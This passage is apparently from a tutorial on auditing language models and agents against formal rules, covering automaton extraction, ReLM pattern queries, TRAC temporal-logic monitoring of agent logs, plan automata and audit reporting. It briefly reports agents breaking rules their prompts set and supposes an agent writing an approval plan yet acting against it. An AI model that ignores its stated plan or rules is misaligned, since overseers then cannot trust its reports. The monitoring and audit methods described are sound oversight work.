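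A compression score can show that the model doesn't follow the guide's states, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. To find out, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 generated routes, adding a false street only where a route could not follow the real ones. The map for the model trained on random walks contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the model's false streets. The reconstruction is itself a kind of extraction that starts from the guide's structure and changes it only where the generated routes don't fit.

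### Searching for strings that match a pattern

Regular-expression queries are more direct when the auditor already knows what a forbidden string looks like. For the approval rule, the pattern for forbidden strings is

w(a|w)* | (a|w)*ww(a|w)*,

meaning any string that starts with w or contains ww. The shortest-path search in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* follows only symbols that the truncation rule keeps, and treats the negative logarithm of each symbol's probability as a distance. In the running example with the lower write probability, it would return aww after running the model on 186 prefixes, while sampling would need thousands of strings.

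The search can't prove that no match exists. With top-p at 0.95 in that example, the model generates only a's, but any string of a's could still be the start of a forbidden string, so the search would never end unless the auditor set a maximum length. Comparing an extracted automaton with the guide always ends, although what the comparison shows about the model depends on how faithfully the extracted automaton represents it.

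A pattern also lets the auditor rank a very large set of answers. The ReLM paper tested GPT-2 XL on George Washington's date of birth and allowed any date as an answer. The model ranked 4 July 1732 first, and the correct date, 22 February 1732, was among its top ten. A multiple-choice test with only a few dates could have made the model look right or wrong, depending on the dates offered.

The original paper reported that its method found valid web addresses memorised by GPT-2 up to 15 times as fast as ordinary sampling, which wastes time on duplicates and malformed addresses. *Replicating ReLM Results* found a speedup of about 10 times, using a tenth of the samples. Both papers used GPT-2 models, so they don't show how large the gain would be on current models.

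Restricting the answers can also change what a test measures. When guessing the last word of a passage, the smallest GPT-2 was right 27 percent of the time if it could choose any word, and 52 percent if it had to choose a word from the passage, excluding common ones such as "it". In the replication, the figures were 35 and 48 percent on 100 passages. The higher scores measure the model together with the restriction, just as an audit with a mask measures the masked system.

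### Auditing the logs of deployed agents

An agent outputs messages, commands and tool calls, which the auditor first has to label as events. Some events also come from outside the agent. In a real version of the running example, a person gives the approvals, and the agent chooses only what to do after them. To extract an automaton, the auditor would have to control those inputs and return the agent to the same situation many times. The auditor can check existing logs against the guide without doing either.

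Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, do this with temporal logic. Their method, TRAC, has two parts. A labeller decides which basic statements are true at each step, such as "the agent opened a door", and a program then works out what the rule still requires of the remaining steps. In their forward-looking logic, the approval rule is

¬w ∧ □(¬a → ○¬w),

where □ means "from now on" and ○ means "at the next step". The first event must not be a write, and no write may follow an event other than an approval. On the string aww, the program rewrites the formula after each event:

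| Event | What the rest of the string must satisfy | Matching guide state |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | ¬w ∧ □(¬a → ○¬w) | 0 |
| a | □(¬a → ○¬w) | 1 |
| w | ¬w ∧ □(¬a → ○¬w) | 0 |
| w | false | D |

The formulas play the same role as the guide's states. Alamdari and colleagues prefer them to an automaton because a person can read what the rule still requires and the auditor can add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything.

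The experiments compared TRAC with language-model judges that read the whole log and the rules in plain English. The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated environments: delivering packages by truck, cooking, and doing a science experiment. The truck environment had 27 rules, such as delivering one package before another, and the other two had four and five. Some judges also received examples of compliance and violation, and some received perfect labels for every step. The comparison covered 40 runs and used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

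TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a seven-billion-parameter model as the labeller, it matched or beat much larger judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perfect labels didn't reliably help the judges, so their main difficulty seems to have been following the order of events. In a separate test with made-up events, smaller models had to check whether one event eventually followed another, and their accuracy began to fall once the two were about ten steps apart. Frontier models did well on that rule, but their accuracy also fell on a more complex one. A program that follows the formula makes no such mistakes at any distance, though newer judges may do better than the ones tested.

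The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself with perfect labels. Its errors could therefore come only from labelling, and a badly translated rule would not have shown up as an error. The proof that its verdicts are correct also assumes perfect labels. The models labelled 98 or 99 percent of statements correctly in the science environment and 87 to 99 percent in the cooking one, but only 77 to 79 percent in the truck environment. Larger models were hardly more accurate there, which suggests that a single action often doesn't reveal facts such as which parts of the truck are free.

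Occasional labelling errors add up over a long log. If a log needs 100 labels and each has a 0.98 probability of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 13 percent. A missed approval makes a permitted write look like a violation, and a missed write can hide a real violation. The auditor should check every reported violation against the original log, and also read some logs without reported violations to look for missed ones.

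Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to predict violations up to three steps ahead and intervene, for example by repeating in the prompt the rule that was at risk of being broken. For every combination of model and environment, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations. As with a mask, a low violation rate in logs from such runs may be due to the monitor rather than the agent.

### Automata built from written plans

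Researchers can also build an automaton from what a model writes about a task. In *Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models*, Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 for numbered instructions for tasks such as crossing a road. Their program turned each step into a state, and words such as "if" and "wait" into conditions on the transitions.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2024), Yang, Bhatt and colleagues applied this to driving. Llama 2, Meta's seven-billion-parameter language model, wrote a plan and then rephrased it using a fixed list of observations and actions. The researchers combined the resulting automaton with a model of the traffic and checked it against 15 driving rules. They then trained the language model to prefer whichever of two plans satisfied more rules. With this training, the share of satisfied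 rules rose from 60 percent to above 90 percent.

The check found an easily overlooked fault in the original plan for a right turn. The driver first looks for cars from the left and then waits for pedestrians to clear. If a car arrives during the wait, the driver turns into its path. In the plan written after training, the driver checks for cars and pedestrians together, and this plan satisfied every rule. But it no longer depends on the traffic light, so none of the rules can have required a green light for a right turn. Local law determines whether turning without one is acceptable, and the check could only detect violations of the rules it was given.

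In this study the plan's automaton controlled the actions, so checking the plan was the right test. It would not be enough for an agent that writes a plan and then chooses each action separately, because the agent may not follow its plan. Finding out what such an agent does requires auditing its actions. For example, it could write "ask for approval before each write", which gives exactly the guide of the running example, and still write twice on one approval. The agents in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments broke rules that their prompts had told them to follow. Another sample could also produce a different plan, and the rephrasing step can introduce mistakes.

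### Choosing a test

The question usually narrows the choice to one or two tests:

| Question | Test | Access needed | Size it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do users receive a forbidden string? | sample the model and run the guide | text | any alphabet |
| Which permitted strings does the model exclude? | sample the guide and query the model | membership answers | any alphabet |
| Can the model produce a known kind of forbidden string? | regular-expression query | next-symbol probabilities | full token vocabularies |
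| Does the model track the guide's states? | compression and distinction | next-symbol probabilities | guides with millions of states |
| What rule does the model follow instead? | extraction and comparison | membership answers, preferably with labels | tens or hundreds of symbols, up to a few thousand states |
| Did an agent break the rule in past runs? | temporal logic on labelled logs | logs | any number of events that can be labelled reliably |

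It makes sense to sample first. If many strings break the rule, the auditor already has the main result, and extraction is likely to be slow. A sample with no violations may be enough when a violation does little harm, but usually not when it does serious harm. At one violation in 4,330 strings, a system that handles 100,000 requests a day would break the rule about 23 times a day, yet 1,000 samples would probably contain no violations. For a model whose violations are rare but harmful, extraction is most useful if the alphabet is small, and a regular-expression query is most useful if the alphabet is large and the forbidden pattern is known.

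Khmelnitsky and colleagues found in their comparison that extraction doesn't always find more errors than sampling. But its witnesses are shorter, so they are easier to explain to the people who will fix the fault.

### What the audit report must state

A reader can't interpret or repeat an audit without knowing how the auditor defined the model's language and how well the extracted automaton matched it. The last column shows what a report on the original running example might contain.

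| Item | Why it matters | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| model version and prompt | a different prompt gives a different language | the model in the table of probabilities, no prompt |
| truncation rule, temperature and any mask | they decide which strings count as possible | every symbol with a probability above zero, no mask |
| alphabet and labelling | errors in labelling look like errors by the model | a for an approval, w for a write |
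| guide version | a corrected guide can change every result | approval rule, three states |
| fidelity and its test distribution | it limits what a clean comparison can show | no disagreement on 439 new strings from the model, so at most 1% with 95% confidence |
| confirmed witnesses | unconfirmed ones may be false alarms | aww; all witnesses share one first disputed choice |
| queries spent and reason for stopping | a short search may have missed errors | 11 strings for the L⋆ table; the final test found no counterexample |

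If the extraction did not finish, the report should also give the size of the last automaton and the limit that ended the run. If the auditor confirmed no witnesses, the report should give the upper bound on the violation rate, the distribution it refers to and the maximum string length tested, because "no violations found" is too vague.
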